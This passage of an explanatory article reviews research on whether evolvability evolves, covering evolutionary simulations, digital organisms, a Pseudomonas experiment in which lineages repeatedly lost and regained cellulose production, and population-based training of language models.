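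Draghi and Wagner accept that this argument "may be damning" for mutators, but think it is weaker for modifiers that change what later mutations do. If a mutation is beneficial only in animals that have a certain modifier, offspring that inherit the mutation without the modifier gain nothing from it, so the mutation spreads mainly in animals that have both. Selection therefore keeps restoring the combination that recombination breaks up. In Draghi and Wagner's simulations, evolvability increased both with and without recombination. Some modifiers avoid the problem because they affect only the DNA right next to them, which recombination rarely separates from them. Sniegowski and Murphy acknowledge these modifiers but regard them as special cases.

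The remaining objection is that an evolvable genotype goes extinct if a better mutant it produces takes over. This is true of any genotype that produces a successful mutant, but the capacity to produce further improvements can persist if the mutant inherits it. Draghi and Wagner reply that this capacity needs to be only partly heritable, just as offspring need only resemble their parents for ordinary selection to work. If each new mutation had a 10% chance of destroying a modifier's effect, about 66% of lineages would still have the effect after four mutations. Because indirect selection has a short horizon, that could easily be enough. Whether real modifiers last this long has to be tested, and the answer probably differs between modifiers.

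None of the four objections rules out indirect selection. Recombination is the strongest limit on it, so the best evidence comes from asexual microbes and may not generalise well to animals.

### Selection for fitness and evolvability together

Andreas Wagner proposes that evolvability can spread through mutations that also raise fitness. His proposal avoids most of these difficulties because selection can favour such mutations before any later benefits appear.

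His main evidence is an experiment on a yellow fluorescent protein. In *Selection enhances protein evolvability by increasing mutational robustness and foldability*, Zheng, Guo and Wagner (2020) put the protein's gene into *E. coli* and evolved it in two phases, each with four rounds of mutation and selection.

In the first phase, Zheng and colleagues varied how strongly they selected 12 populations for yellow light. In four populations, only the brightest 20% or so of cells survived each round. In another four, every cell that glowed visibly above the background survived, about 65% of them. The last four had no selection. In the second phase, they selected all 12 equally strongly for green light, keeping only the greenest 0.01% of cells.

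The strongly selected populations became green fastest, even though weak selection had left more genetic diversity, some of which might have been useful for making green light. Only two mutations shifted the protein's colour from yellow to green. When the second phase began, neither was more common in the strongly selected populations, and one was rarer, but both spread faster there.

The other mutations explain this. They arose about 400 times as often as the two colour-changing ones, and most were harmful or had little effect. A protein that acquired a colour-changing mutation therefore tended to acquire harmful ones too, which could stop it from folding into its working shape. Strong selection for yellow had favoured five mutations that helped the protein fold or kept more of it soluble. These made the protein brighter and better able to tolerate harmful mutations. When Zheng and colleagues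 randomly mutated the populations at the end of the first phase, cells greener than the ancestor were 3.8 times as common in the strongly selected populations as in the weakly selected ones.

They also tried to separate each mutation's direct benefit from the benefit it gave through robustness. One of the five mutations increased the number of green-glowing cells by about 7% on its own. When they added random mutations to both this variant and the original protein, the variant's advantage rose to 39%, so most of its benefit came from robustness. Across all five mutations, robustness accounted for an average of more than 75% of the benefit.

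Andreas Wagner concludes that the gain in evolvability was not just a by-product of selection for fitness. This seems a little too strong. The 75% figure concerns how much the mutations helped cells to glow green, but the mutations first spread in populations selected for yellow. Robustness probably helped them spread there too, since four of the five kept the yellow glow clearly stronger after random damage. However, the figure does not measure how much of this initial spread was due to robustness and how much to brighter cells.

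Zheng and colleagues also used a very high mutation rate, averaging 0.84 changes per protein per round, which makes robustness unusually valuable. They expect that the direct benefit would let these mutations spread at lower rates too, but say it is still unknown whether strong selection would improve evolvability as much.

Gene duplication may work in a similar way. Andreas Wagner describes an experiment with *Salmonella* bacteria that relied on one enzyme both for a step in making the amino acid histidine, which it did well, and for a step in making tryptophan, which it did badly. The bacteria could get neither amino acid from their surroundings. Extra copies of the enzyme's gene helped immediately by producing more of the enzyme. They also gave later mutations more places to occur and allowed one copy to change while another kept doing the original job. Within 3,000 generations, some copies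 had become efficient at the tryptophan step.

How much this route explains depends on how many mutations improve both fitness and evolvability. The two often conflict. In a study of two other enzymes that Andreas Wagner cites, more than 40% of the mutations that made the enzyme more soluble reduced fitness. Copying and using extra genes also takes resources, and by one estimate almost 99% of DNA duplications in fruit flies are harmful. Many mutations that raise fitness also reduce evolvability, because a population close to the best available genotype has fewer and smaller improvements left. Wagner acknowledges that mutations with conflicting effects may be far more numerous than those that improve both. He told the University of Zurich in 2020 that, with an example where selection for fitness and for evolvability go together, "there is no need for this controversy". His example shows that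 the two need not conflict, but not how often they coincide.

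## Do shifting objectives make populations quicker to adapt?

The *E. coli* in the long-term experiment evolved under constant conditions, and the target for the fluorescent proteins changed only once. Researchers can change the target thousands of times in a computer simulation and record every mutation. Populations in several such simulations became quicker to adapt, but often only to targets that resembled earlier ones.

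### A target that moves at random

Draghi and Wagner simulated organisms with two traits and two genes. The traits give each organism a position on a plane. Each gene sets the length and direction of an arrow, and the two arrows laid end to end lead to the organism's position. Fitness is 1/(0.01 + d), where d is the distance from that position to the best one.

Most mutations lengthen or shorten an arrow by up to 0.5, while rarer ones turn it to a random new direction. An arrow's direction represents pleiotropy because it determines how strongly the gene affects one trait relative to the other.

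The angle between the arrows determines how easily an organism can adapt. Suppose it needs to move one unit at right angles to its first arrow. If the arrows are 85° apart, it can lengthen the second by about 1 unit and shorten the first by 0.09. If they are 5° apart, it must lengthen the second by about 11.5 units and shorten the first by 11.4, which takes at least 46 mutations.

Draghi and Wagner evolved populations of 600 individuals and moved the best position 1,000 times, once every 1,000 generations, to a random point within a disc. The median angle was about 59° with recombination and 60° without, compared with an expected average of 45° if selection had no effect on the angle. This was a moderate but consistent increase in evolvability.

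Wide angles became common mainly because populations with them were hard to displace. Draghi and Wagner put one mutant among 99 residents in a new environment where all were equally fit at first. A mutant with a 45° angle took over in 5.8% of trials if the residents' angle was 0°, but in only 1.1% if it was 90°. The mutant's own angle mattered less. Against residents with a 45° angle, mutants with a 0° angle took over in 1.7% of trials, and mutants with a 90° angle took over in 2.8%.

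Part of the explanation is that a mutation in an arrow's direction usually moves the organism a long way. A move that large can help when the population is far from the best position, but nearly always does harm when the population is close to it. A population with a wide angle gets close quickly through changes in length, so a new direction has little time to spread. A population with a narrow angle stays far away for longer, so a mutant with a different angle is more likely to take over.

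When populations started at the best position and that position never moved, the angle did not evolve. Any mutation that changed the angle also moved the organism away from the best position and so lowered its fitness. The same effect preserved wide angles between moves of the target, which may be why the time between moves made no significant difference.

The targets in these simulations were new each time, so the populations had no old solution to return to. They evolved a general ability to move in any direction on the plane. The pattern of change also affected what evolved. When Draghi and Wagner moved the target along only one trait at a time, the arrows tended to line up with the traits, and the median angle rose to about 67° with recombination.

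### Goals that share parts

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon introduced modularly varying goals, which change over time but are made up of the same kinds of sub-goals. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, note that populations can evolve much faster under such goals than under a constant goal. *Facilitated Variation*, by Merav Parter, Kashtan and Alon, tested whether populations that had evolved under these goals adapted faster only to old goals or also to new ones.

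Some of their simulated organisms were logic circuits with four inputs, x, y, w and z, each either 0 or 1. One goal was to compute

(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Every 20 generations the goal could change, for example by replacing one XOR with EQ, which gives 1 if the inputs are equal. Each simulation lasted 100,000 generations. For comparison, other populations evolved under a fixed goal.

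Within a few thousand generations, the populations with changing goals could usually adapt to a returning goal with one or two mutations, and often in a single generation. The fixed-goal populations needed about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations to reach the same goal. Much of this difference is due to memory. The populations with changing goals had been selected for the goal many times before, so their genomes kept an old solution within a few mutations' reach, whereas the fixed-goal populations had never been selected for it.

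Parter and colleagues tested both kinds of population on new goals by mixing them in equal numbers and recording whose descendants took over. When the new goal combined old parts in a new way, the populations that had evolved under changing goals won about 75% of the contests. When one part was entirely new, they won about 70%. On randomly chosen goals, the two sides were equally likely to win. The circuits had therefore become more adaptable, but only to goals with the same structure as the old ones.

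Results were weaker for simulated RNA molecules, which were selected for folding into a target shape. Populations with changing goals won about 68% of contests when the target was a new combination of parts, but had no significant advantage when one of the parts was new.

When the goal alternated between unrelated targets, populations usually evolved no good way to adapt quickly to both. Sometimes two unrelated goals happened to have solutions only a few mutations apart, and populations evolved to switch rapidly between them. Even these populations generally remained very poor at adapting to new goals, so memory of past goals can evolve without broader adaptability.

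The populations with changing goals also had less genetic variation than the fixed-goal ones, so their advantage came from variability.

This advantage disappeared quickly once the goal stopped changing. With even slight selection for smaller circuits, the ability to produce useful new variants fell within a few tens of generations, because easily rewired circuits usually contain more parts than they need for any one goal. But in Draghi and Wagner's model, a wide angle did not appear to reduce fitness, and it persisted under stable conditions. How long evolvability lasts under a constant objective therefore depends partly on how much it reduces fitness.

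### Old and new tasks in digital organisms

*Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest comparison between recurring and novel objectives. Its experiments used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Each population could hold up to 22,500 programs, each 100 instructions long. A program that performed a rewarded logical task received more computing time, so it could copy itself faster.

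Environment A rewarded three tasks and penalised three others, while environment B did the opposite. After about 30,000 generations, Kumawat and colleagues took the most common program from each population and made every possible version with one or two mutations, more than three million in all. They then counted how many of these versions were perfectly adapted to the environment that the original program was not adapted to.

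| How the environment changed | Median number of mutants adapted to the other environment |
|---|---|
| Always A | 1 |
| Between A and B, about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Between A and B, about every 30 generations | about 45,800 |
| Between random sets of rewarded tasks, about every 30 generations | 16 |

When environments A and B alternated every 30 generations, about 1.5% of a program's possible mutants were perfectly adapted to the other environment. When environments were instead chosen at random from 64 possibilities, each returned only about once every 1,900 generations on average, and the programs did not evolve the ability to adapt easily to the others.

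Switching every three generations was less effective than switching every 30, presumably because populations had too little time to adapt before the next change. With 300 generations between switches, selection had longer to favour programs whose mutants stayed adapted to the current environment. Populations that had evolved easy access to the other environment under the 30-generation regime adapted fastest even when the researchers changed how often the environment switched.

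In another set of experiments, Kumawat and colleagues let the mutation rate evolve from a starting level of one mutation per 1,000 copied instructions. The rate stayed close to that level when A and B alternated every 30 generations, but fell to less than a hundredth of it in a constant environment.

The evolved programs then had another 30,000 generations to adapt to 127 new tasks. Among programs that had evolved with a fixed mutation rate, past conditions made no significant difference, even though some had tens of thousands of mutants suited to an old environment. Among those whose mutation rates had evolved, programs from the 30-generation regime acquired a median of about 42 tasks, compared with 30 for the original ancestor and 18 for programs from the three-generation regime.

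Swapping the mutation rates confirmed that they caused the differences. Programs from the fixed-rate experiment showed the same differences when given the evolved rates, and programs from the other experiment lost them when given the ancestral rate. The abilities to return to old tasks and to learn new ones had evolved together in the same populations but had different causes, so a population could be very good at returning to old solutions and still be no better than others at new tasks.

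The conditions that favour fast switching between phenotypes can differ from those that favour adaptation to new environments. In another Avida study, *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019) compared harsh and benign cyclic changes. Populations under harsh changes switched between phenotypes more readily, and their genomes contained remnants of code acquired and disabled over repeated cycles. Canino-Koning and colleagues attribute the faster switching to repeated collapses in population size, which kept populations close to genotypes where a switch was easy. However, populations under benign changes were more diverse and adapted better to entirely new environments.

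### Evolution as learning from examples

Ideas from machine learning can help explain why only some histories of selection prepare a population for new targets. A learner can memorise its training examples or find a pattern that also holds for examples it has not seen. It overfits when it matches the details of its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, applied this idea to simulated gene networks that turn an embryo into an adult. They represented the adults as insects with four parts: antennae, forewings, hindwings and a tail. Each target was a combination of present and absent parts. The researchers evolved populations while switching between three targets from a family of eight, then tested which adults the evolved networks tended to produce from random embryos. A network that had generalised,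 rather than memorised its past targets, would produce some of the other five as well as the original three.

Memorisation depended on how often the target changed. Noise in the environment and a penalty on connections between genes both made networks more likely to produce the unseen targets. Programmers reduce overfitting in similar ways, by adding noise to training data or penalising large weights. The connection penalty probably helps because it discourages links that reflect accidents of the training targets. For example, if every insect with a tail in the three targets lacked antennae, a network might link the two traits even though other members of the family have a tail and antennae. The penalty makes such a link less worthwhile, while links that build a single part remain useful for every target that includes that part.

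Kouvaris and colleagues argue that selection can, without foresight, prepare a population for a target it has never faced, if that target shares regularities with past ones. The argument is convincing for families of related targets and is consistent with the results on logic circuits, but it gives no reason to expect faster adaptation to unrelated targets.

A population can learn from varied conditions without the overall environment changing over time. *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity* (Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan, 2025) models a population in which each individual meets its own randomly chosen conditions in every generation, while the overall mix of conditions stays the same. This favours genotypes with steady fitness across conditions, even if others have somewhat higher average fitness.

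Ferretti and colleagues illustrate the problem using a signal of strength 2 that is present in every environment and a signal of strength 5 that takes a different form in each. A specialist that relies equally on the strong signals from two familiar environments scores about 3.5 in each but nothing in a third. A generalist that relies on the weak signal scores 2 in all three. In their simulations, the bias towards generalists was clearest in populations of around 100. But a generalist copes with a new environment without changing, so the model does not show that variety makes populations adapt faster.

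### Evolvability without pressure to adapt

Lehman and Stanley (2013), in *Evolvability Is Inevitable*, argue that evolvability can increase even if no genotype is better adapted than another. They use the broader definition of evolvability, which does not require variation to be useful. In their simplest model, organisms live on a grid of niches, or ways of life. An organism's evolvability is the probability that it moves to a neighbouring niche in each generation, and this probability can mutate up or down.

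When Lehman and Stanley kept the population size fixed and applied no selection, average evolvability did not change over 3,000 generations, but it appeared to rise when they averaged by niche. For example, if 90 organisms with an evolvability of 0.04 remain in one niche and ten with an evolvability of 0.14 have each spread to a different niche, the average is 0.05 over organisms but 0.13 over niches. A biologist who sampled one organism from each niche would greatly overestimate how evolvable the population was.

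Evolvability actually increased when Lehman and Stanley let the population grow and limited each niche to five organisms. Every organism produced two offspring, but those that entered a full niche died. Lineages that moved between niches more often were more likely to find empty ones, where their descendants could multiply. Evolvability also increased among simulated robots in a maze, where each robot's niche depended on where it finished. It rose significantly less in a version that assigned niches at random.

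This explanation does not require a changing target, but it does involve a kind of selection, because lineages that reach empty niches leave more descendants. Lehman and Stanley accept that filling niches rewards evolvability indirectly, and they expect no increase in evolvability if every niche is full from the start.

Wilder and Stanley (2015), in *Reconciling Explanations for the Evolution of Evolvability*, compared changing targets with direct rewards for being different. They simulated populations of 100 gene networks for 2,000 generations and repeated each simulation 500 times. Some populations had a fixed target, some had a target that changed every 100 generations, and some had no selection. In others, an individual's fitness fell as more individuals shared its phenotype.

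Wilder and Stanley measured individual evolvability by counting the different phenotypes among 500 mutants of each individual. For the population, they counted the different phenotypes among all the mutants together. For example, if two individuals can each produce six phenotypes, each scores six, but together they score six if the phenotypes are the same and 12 if none overlap.

Changing targets made individuals more evolvable than a fixed target or no selection did. But whole populations were no more evolvable than under no selection, and perhaps slightly less, because the individuals were genetically similar and produced overlapping sets of mutants. Rewarding rare phenotypes made both individuals and populations most evolvable. Wilder and Stanley conclude that population-level evolvability matters more for innovation. This is reasonable if the aim is to discover many new forms, but their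 measure counts all new phenotypes equally, so it cannot show how quickly a population would return to a particular old one.

Modularity can also evolve for reasons unrelated to changing targets. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) found that selecting for fewer or shorter connections as well as performance made networks more modular and more evolvable than selecting for performance alone. The type of mutation also affects whether modularity evolves. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) found that mutations that add random numbers to connection strengths rarely produce modularity.

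These alternatives make it hard to infer a history of changing objectives from high evolvability alone, but they are much less able to explain memory of particular old objectives. In the fixed-rate experiments of Kumawat and colleagues, all populations had the same mutation rate and size limit, and the environment changed equally often in the random and 30-generation regimes. Yet the programs had tens of thousands of mutants suited to the other environment only when A and B kept returning. A general tendency to produce variety would not account for that difference.

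## What happened when bacteria had to regain a lost trait again and again?

Digital organisms that repeatedly switched between two environments evolved genomes that often needed only one or two mutations to readapt to the other environment. Barnett and colleagues looked for the same effect in living bacteria, and their experiment is the closest biological parallel to a model regaining a removed behaviour. Over three years, they made lineages of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* repeatedly lose and regain a trait, each time through a new mutation, and any lineage that failed to do so died out.

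### The rules of the experiment

The trait was the overproduction of cellulose, which glues cells together. Bacteria with the trait and bacteria without it each create conditions that favour the other type. In an unshaken vial of broth, the bacteria soon use up the dissolved oxygen, and more enters only at the surface. Mutants that overproduce cellulose stick together and form a mat there, close to the oxygen. Making cellulose takes resources, so once a mat exists, a mutant that stops making it saves those resources and can still live in the mat.

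The experiment had four populations of eight lineages, each descended from one founding genotype. Each cycle began with a vial founded by a single colony of cellulose producers. After six days, the researchers spread a diluted sample on a plate and looked for colonies of non-producers, which look different. They used one of these colonies to found a new vial, waited three days, looked for producers, and then repeated the cycle. If a plate had no colony of the required type, that lineage went extinct, and the researchers replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor from the same population.

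Founding each vial from one colony was essential because the other type then had to arise by a new mutation. If the researchers had transferred a mixed sample, both types could have persisted, and a lineage could have passed every test through changes in their proportions alone. Starting from a single colony also let the researchers work out which mutation had caused each switch.

The death of lineages mattered because selection inside a vial favours whichever cells grow best there, regardless of what their descendants can do. Two mutations might stop cellulose production equally well, but a later mutation might easily undo one and be unable to undo the other. That difference affects survival only at the next transition. A lineage that fails 26% of its transitions has about a 5% chance of getting through ten in a row, while one that fails 10% of them has about a 35% chance. The more reliable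 lineage also has longer to replace those that fail. The researchers therefore selected for evolvability without measuring it. They concluded from the lineages' family trees that all four populations would have died out early if survivors had not been allowed to replace the failures.

### The fates of the four populations

Populations A and C evolved into mutators when each lost the use of a DNA-repair gene. The mutation rate across the genome rose 300-fold in A, which lost the use of *mutS*, and 350-fold in C, which lost the use of *uvrD*. In both populations, descendants of the first mutator took over.

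The mutator's defect in population A increased mutations across the whole genome, but it also made one particular trait easy to reverse. Barnett (2022) explains in his doctoral thesis, *How bias in the production of phenotypic variation shapes and is shaped*, that bacteria without a working *mutS* are especially likely to gain or lose letters in long runs of the DNA letter G. One such run lies in a gene that affects cellulose production, and changes in its length switched production on and off fairly consistently.

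Population D died out at the 48th transition, when none of its eight lineages evolved cellulose producers. The same thing happened both times Barnett replayed the end of the experiment. In the lineage that had taken over, non-producers could already form a mat to some extent, so selection for producers was weaker, but the lineage was not at a genetic dead end.

Population B kept its original mutation rate across the genome but evolved a very high rate in a small part of one gene. The researchers put it through 80 transitions, stopping only when one lineage's descendants had stably taken over.

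### How the switch evolved

The researchers identified 548 mutations across 84 genes in population B. Of these, 394 affected the regulation of cyclic-di-GMP, a signalling molecule that turns on cellulose production when the cell contains enough of the molecule. Another 67 affected the machinery that makes the cellulose.

Damaging the machinery stops production quickly but makes it harder to restart. Barnett compares an irreparable mutation of this kind to "locking the door and throwing away the key". By the counts in Barnett's thesis, 53 lineages had a newly damaged machinery gene when they began a phase in which they had to regain cellulose production. Of these, 38 (72%) went extinct in that phase, compared with 18 (8%) of the 229 lineages that had stopped production in some other way.

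Mutations increasingly affected a gene called *pflu0185*, which eventually accounted for 59% of all transitions. The gene encodes an enzyme that breaks down cyclic-di-GMP, a signalling molecule. When a mutation disables or weakens the enzyme, cyclic-di-GMP builds up and the cell starts to overproduce cellulose.

By the 41st transition, the common ancestor of the final survivors had accumulated 24 mutations in or just before this gene, each of which had switched production on or off. Some had turned production on by weakening the enzyme. The bacteria then had to turn production off again, and often did so through mutations that increased transcription, the process by which a cell reads a gene to make its protein. A larger amount of the weaker enzyme could do the same job as the original. Repeated rounds of this raised transcription to 30 times its original level.

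Frequent transcription makes DNA more prone to mutation. To measure the effect, Barnett and colleagues attached an antibiotic-resistance gene to *pflu0185* so that it worked only after a frameshift, a mutation that changes how the cell divides DNA letters into groups of three. They then counted the resistant cells. Frameshifts in the gene were already three times as common as in the original bacteria.

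The next change involved the seven letters GGTGCCC near the start of the gene, which are followed by another GGTG. When a cell copies its DNA, the two strands can separate and rejoin out of line, with one GGTG paired to the other. The cell then copies the seven letters twice. Because seven is not a multiple of three, the extra letters shift how the cell reads everything after them and disable the enzyme.

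Two identical sequences side by side slip out of line much more easily than the original did. If the cell loses the extra copy, the gene works again, and the same happens if it gains two more:

| Extra copies of GGTGCCC | Extra letters | Enzyme | Cellulose overproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Works | Off |
| 1 | 7 | Disabled | On |
| 3 | 21 | Works | Off |
| 5 | 35 | Disabled | On |

The first extra copy raised the frameshift rate another 150-fold, to about 450 times the rate in the original bacteria. With five extra copies, the rate was more than 10,000 times the original. When the researchers put the unmodified gene and its resistance marker elsewhere in the genome of an evolved strain, the rate there was not significantly higher. This is good evidence that the increase was confined to the switch.

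### Did the switch help the bacteria regain the trait?

As lineages came to rely on the switch, extinctions in population B fell from 26% to 10% per transition. A cell that inherited the first duplication had about five times the odds of surviving the next transition as a cell that inherited any other mutation.

However, most of the improvement was in losing cellulose production. In Barnett's thesis, where the counts differ slightly, failures to lose it fell from 29% to 4%, while failures to regain it fell only from 21% to 15%. This is because a cell with two copies produces cellulose and can easily lose the unstable extra copy, but regaining production from a single copy requires a new duplication, which is much rarer.

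Late in the experiment, one lineage reversed this pattern. It lost a single DNA letter upstream of the repeat, after which a duplication corrected the reading of the gene instead of disrupting it. The state without cellulose overproduction was now the unstable one, so the trait became easier to regain than to lose. A very small change can therefore determine which direction a switch favours.

A follow-up experiment required the bacteria to switch quickly in both directions. In the main experiment, lineages could often survive without an extreme mutation rate because each vial held around 10 billion cells and had several days to produce the required mutant. Barnett and colleagues therefore founded 32 lineages from a genotype with one extra copy, made the populations 30 times smaller, and allowed only 24 hours for each transition. Partway through, they began to require at least five colonies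 of the right type instead of one.

Most lineages passed the first transition by losing their extra copy, which restored the original seven-letter sequence. All of these lineages failed to regain cellulose production the next day. The lineages that lasted had stopped production by adding copies instead. After ten transitions, the survivors had an average of eight extra copies, and some had as many as 16.

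Both groups had lost the trait equally after the first day, so testing only for cellulose production would not have distinguished them. The follow-up is also stronger evidence for selection between lineages than the original rise of the switch, because it began with many copies of one genotype and the outcome correlated closely with the number of repeats.

### Why each step paid off at once

The benefits of evolvability usually come later, but in population B each mutation that led to the switch was also immediately useful. The mutations that increased transcription spread because they stopped cellulose production when non-producers had the advantage, and they also happened to make the gene more mutable.

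This fits Andreas Wagner's proposal that evolvability can spread through mutations that also raise fitness. But the immediate benefit does not explain why this route prevailed, because cells that broke their cellulose machinery also stopped production when it was useful to do so. The routes differed in whether lineages that took them could survive later transitions. Selection among cells supplied many ways of switching, and selection among lineages removed those that prevented later switches.

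Luck probably also played a large part. An earlier branch of population B also gained a mutation that increased transcription of *pflu0185* before its first duplications of the seven letters, but it later went extinct. The order of mutations in that branch supports the proposed sequence of events.

### Extra adaptations in fast switchers

Lineages with the switch also picked up more mutations unrelated to cellulose. During the six-day phase, 19 of the 91 transitions that used the switch (21%) came with at least one additional mutation, compared with 10 of the 167 that didn't use it (6%). Many of these mutations were in genes for swimming or sensing chemicals. One gene, which helps cells respond to oxygen, mutated six times in several lineages, which suggests the changes were useful.

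Barnett and colleagues tested some of these mutations in direct competition. Two that arose in succession in the same lineage together raised the fitness of cellulose producers by about 40%. Others had smaller effects or no detectable effect, and one pair raised the fitness of non-producers by about 5% but lowered that of producers by about 10%.

The proposed explanation is that cells that switch early have more time left in the vial to adapt to everything else. The switch also avoids the harmful mutations that a genome-wide mutator would add elsewhere. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the pattern of mutations and did not test it by varying the switching time. If it is right, the fast switchers adapted further because they finished the required change sooner, not because they were better at adapting in general.

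### Similar switches in disease-causing bacteria

Many bacteria that live in or on other organisms have switches of this type, which biologists call contingency loci. These stretches of DNA mutate unusually often and are typically in genes that affect the cell's surface. An average bacterial gene mutates about once in a billion cell divisions, according to *Genomic and Global Approaches to Unravelling How Hypermutable Sequences Influence Bacterial Pathogenesis*, but a contingency locus can mutate as often as once in a thousand.

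*Selective and non‐selective bottlenecks as drivers of the evolution of hypermutable bacterial loci* (De Ste Croix, Holmes and colleagues, 2020) describes how such a switch protects *Neisseria meningitidis*, a cause of meningitis. In one experiment, an antibody killed the bacteria that displayed a certain surface molecule, but those that had switched it off survived, both in the laboratory and in infant rats. Whether a population survived depended partly on how fast it switched.

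De Ste Croix and colleagues argue that bottlenecks, in which a population shrinks to very few cells, were important in the evolution of these loci. Bottlenecks are common in infections. When researchers injected pneumococci into the blood of mice, as few as 10 to 100 cells, and sometimes only one, gave rise to the later infection. This removes most of the variation in the original population, and the survivors' descendants must produce it again, much as bacteria had to in the vials that Barnett and colleagues founded from single colonies.

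A genome can contain several such switches, and some species of *Campylobacter* and *Neisseria* have 30 to 50 genes that may switch this way. Ten independent on-off switches allow 1,024 combinations, so Barnett and colleagues suggest that switches shaped by old conditions could sometimes help in new ones. Their experiment did not test this, because the same two states kept returning.

### How far the result generalises

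*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* treats the experiment as proof that evolvability is a trait that can itself evolve, not just a by-product. That is a fair reading of what happened in population B, but it doesn't establish how often the same thing happens elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues call their regime "contrived" and think such strict selection on lineages is probably limited in nature.

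A reviewer for Arcadia Science, commenting on the preprint by Barnett and colleagues, noted that cells in the experiment first competed inside a vial, and the researchers decided afterwards whether the lineage survived. This kept fast-growing but less evolvable cells from directly displacing other lineages. In an infection, cells and lineages would presumably compete at the same time, which could make selection on lineages much less effective.

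All four populations also went through the same regime. There was no comparison group in which lineages died and multiplied regardless of success, so it is hard to say exactly how much of the outcome was due to lineage selection.

The local switch arose in only one population of four, and nobody knows why two others became mutators instead. Their histories may have mattered, since the founders came from an earlier experiment of the same type and already had about nine mutations each. In population B's founder, irreparable deletions had disabled two of the three genes through which these bacteria most often begin to overproduce cellulose, which may have made its descendants more likely to rely on *pflu0185*.

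## What does population-based training select, and when?

When a lineage of *Pseudomonas* died out, Barnett and colleagues replaced it with a copy of a surviving lineage. Population-based training similarly replaces weak models with copies of stronger ones. To survive, a bacterial lineage had to evolve the required type of colony after each change of conditions, whereas a model only needs a high enough score when the models are compared. Population-based training therefore selects for current performance. How well this predicts later performance depends largely on how long the models train between comparisons.

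### The original algorithm

Jaderberg and colleagues designed population-based training to find good training settings within a single training run. The usual alternatives were to train many models with different settings and keep only the best, or to train a few at a time and use each result to choose the next settings. Their 2017 algorithm works as follows:

1. Several models start with their own random weights and settings. Each trains by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the model's error.
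2. Each model regularly receives a score, such as its average reward in recent games.
3. Once a model has trained for long enough since its last change, the algorithm compares its score with the others. In one version, a model in the bottom 20% takes the weights and settings of a random model in the top 20%.
4. The algorithm alters the copied settings, for example by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2 at random.
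5. Training continues from the copied weights, and the cycle repeats until the run ends and the researchers keep the best model.

A toy problem from the same paper shows why copying weights helps. Two models each have two weights, x and y, which start at 0.9, and the score is 1.2 − (x² + y²). One model's settings let it reduce only x, while the other's let it reduce only y. On its own, each gets stuck at about 1.2 − 0.9² = 0.39. But if the weaker model copies the better one's weights every four steps, it starts with one weight already reduced and can then reduce the other. With slight changes to the settings as well, the models reach the best possible score of 1.2, though most of the gain comes from copying.

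The score used for selection can differ from the quantity that gradient descent improves. In a translation experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues selected models by BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality that training usually cannot target directly. The test score was 22.65, compared with 22.30 for a model whose settings researchers had already tuned heavily. The gains were larger for agents in simulated 3D environments, which averaged 106% of the human level, compared with 93% for the same number of agents with random settings and no copying.

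### Eight language models on one task

Population-based training became popular in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions. It contributed to systems that played a capture-the-flag game at human level and StarCraft II at grandmaster level. However, Xu and colleagues note that it "has seen little use" in post-training, the stage after a language model's pretraining. Their 2026 experiments are among the first to test it there systematically.

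In the main puzzle experiment, eight copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, trained for 66 hours each. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. The copies ran at different speeds, partly because some settings made each training step require more computing. Comparing their latest versions would have favoured whichever copy had used the most computing. A copy that had run for ten hours was therefore compared with the latest version each other copy had produced in its own first ten hours.

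Scores on small test sets are noisy, and frequent copying makes a population too uniform, so Xu and colleagues used a more cautious rule than the original. Only the bottom quarter of learners, two out of eight, can change at any time. What happens to them depends on how far they are behind the best learner. Suppose that the best score is 70 and the standard deviation of the scores is 3:

- If the gap is more than 3.5 points, the learner copies a better one and then alters its settings. This threshold is 5% of the best score or one standard deviation, whichever is larger.
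- If the gap is between 1.4 and 3.5 points, the learner keeps its weights and only alters its settings. The lower threshold is 2% of the best score or a tenth of a standard deviation, whichever is larger.
- If the gap is smaller, nothing changes.

A copy usually comes from one of the current top 30%. It can also come from an older saved version that scored at least as well as the current best, so a lineage can return to one of its own earlier states.

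Xu and colleagues ran the puzzle experiment from carefully tuned settings and again from plausible but poor ones, including a doubled learning rate. The table shows average test accuracy across the eight learners in the last fifth of training.

| Method | Tuned start | Poor start |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| Copying without mutation | 77.7% | 70.1% |
| Copying with mutation | 77.6% | 76.4% |

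From the poor start, independent learners improved at first and then got much worse. Without mutation, all eight learners kept the same poor settings, so selection could act only on differences in their weights. Selection alone raised accuracy by 29 percentage points. With mutation, accuracy rose by another six points, and the median learning rate fell by nearly three quarters over the run. From the tuned start, mutation made almost no difference.

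Each of these experiments selected on one fixed task. In the puzzle experiment, the learners could change how often they practised each of 35 families of puzzles, but the puzzles that determined their fitness stayed the same. The results show that selection can rescue a badly configured population, but not what it would favour under a shifting objective.

### What a copy inherits

In the version by Xu and colleagues, a copy inherits weights, settings and the optimiser state, which is a running record of recent adjustments that influences the next ones. The learners all share the original language model's weights, which stay fixed, and training changes only a much smaller set of added weights. Heritable differences in weights are therefore limited to the added set.

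Mutation changes only the settings, while most of the change in the models comes from gradient descent. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) gives 10,000 training steps as a typical order of magnitude between rounds of selection. Even models with identical settings diverge during this time, because they may train on examples in a different order and, in reinforcement learning, try different actions at random. If one happens to find a good strategy, copying spreads it through the population.

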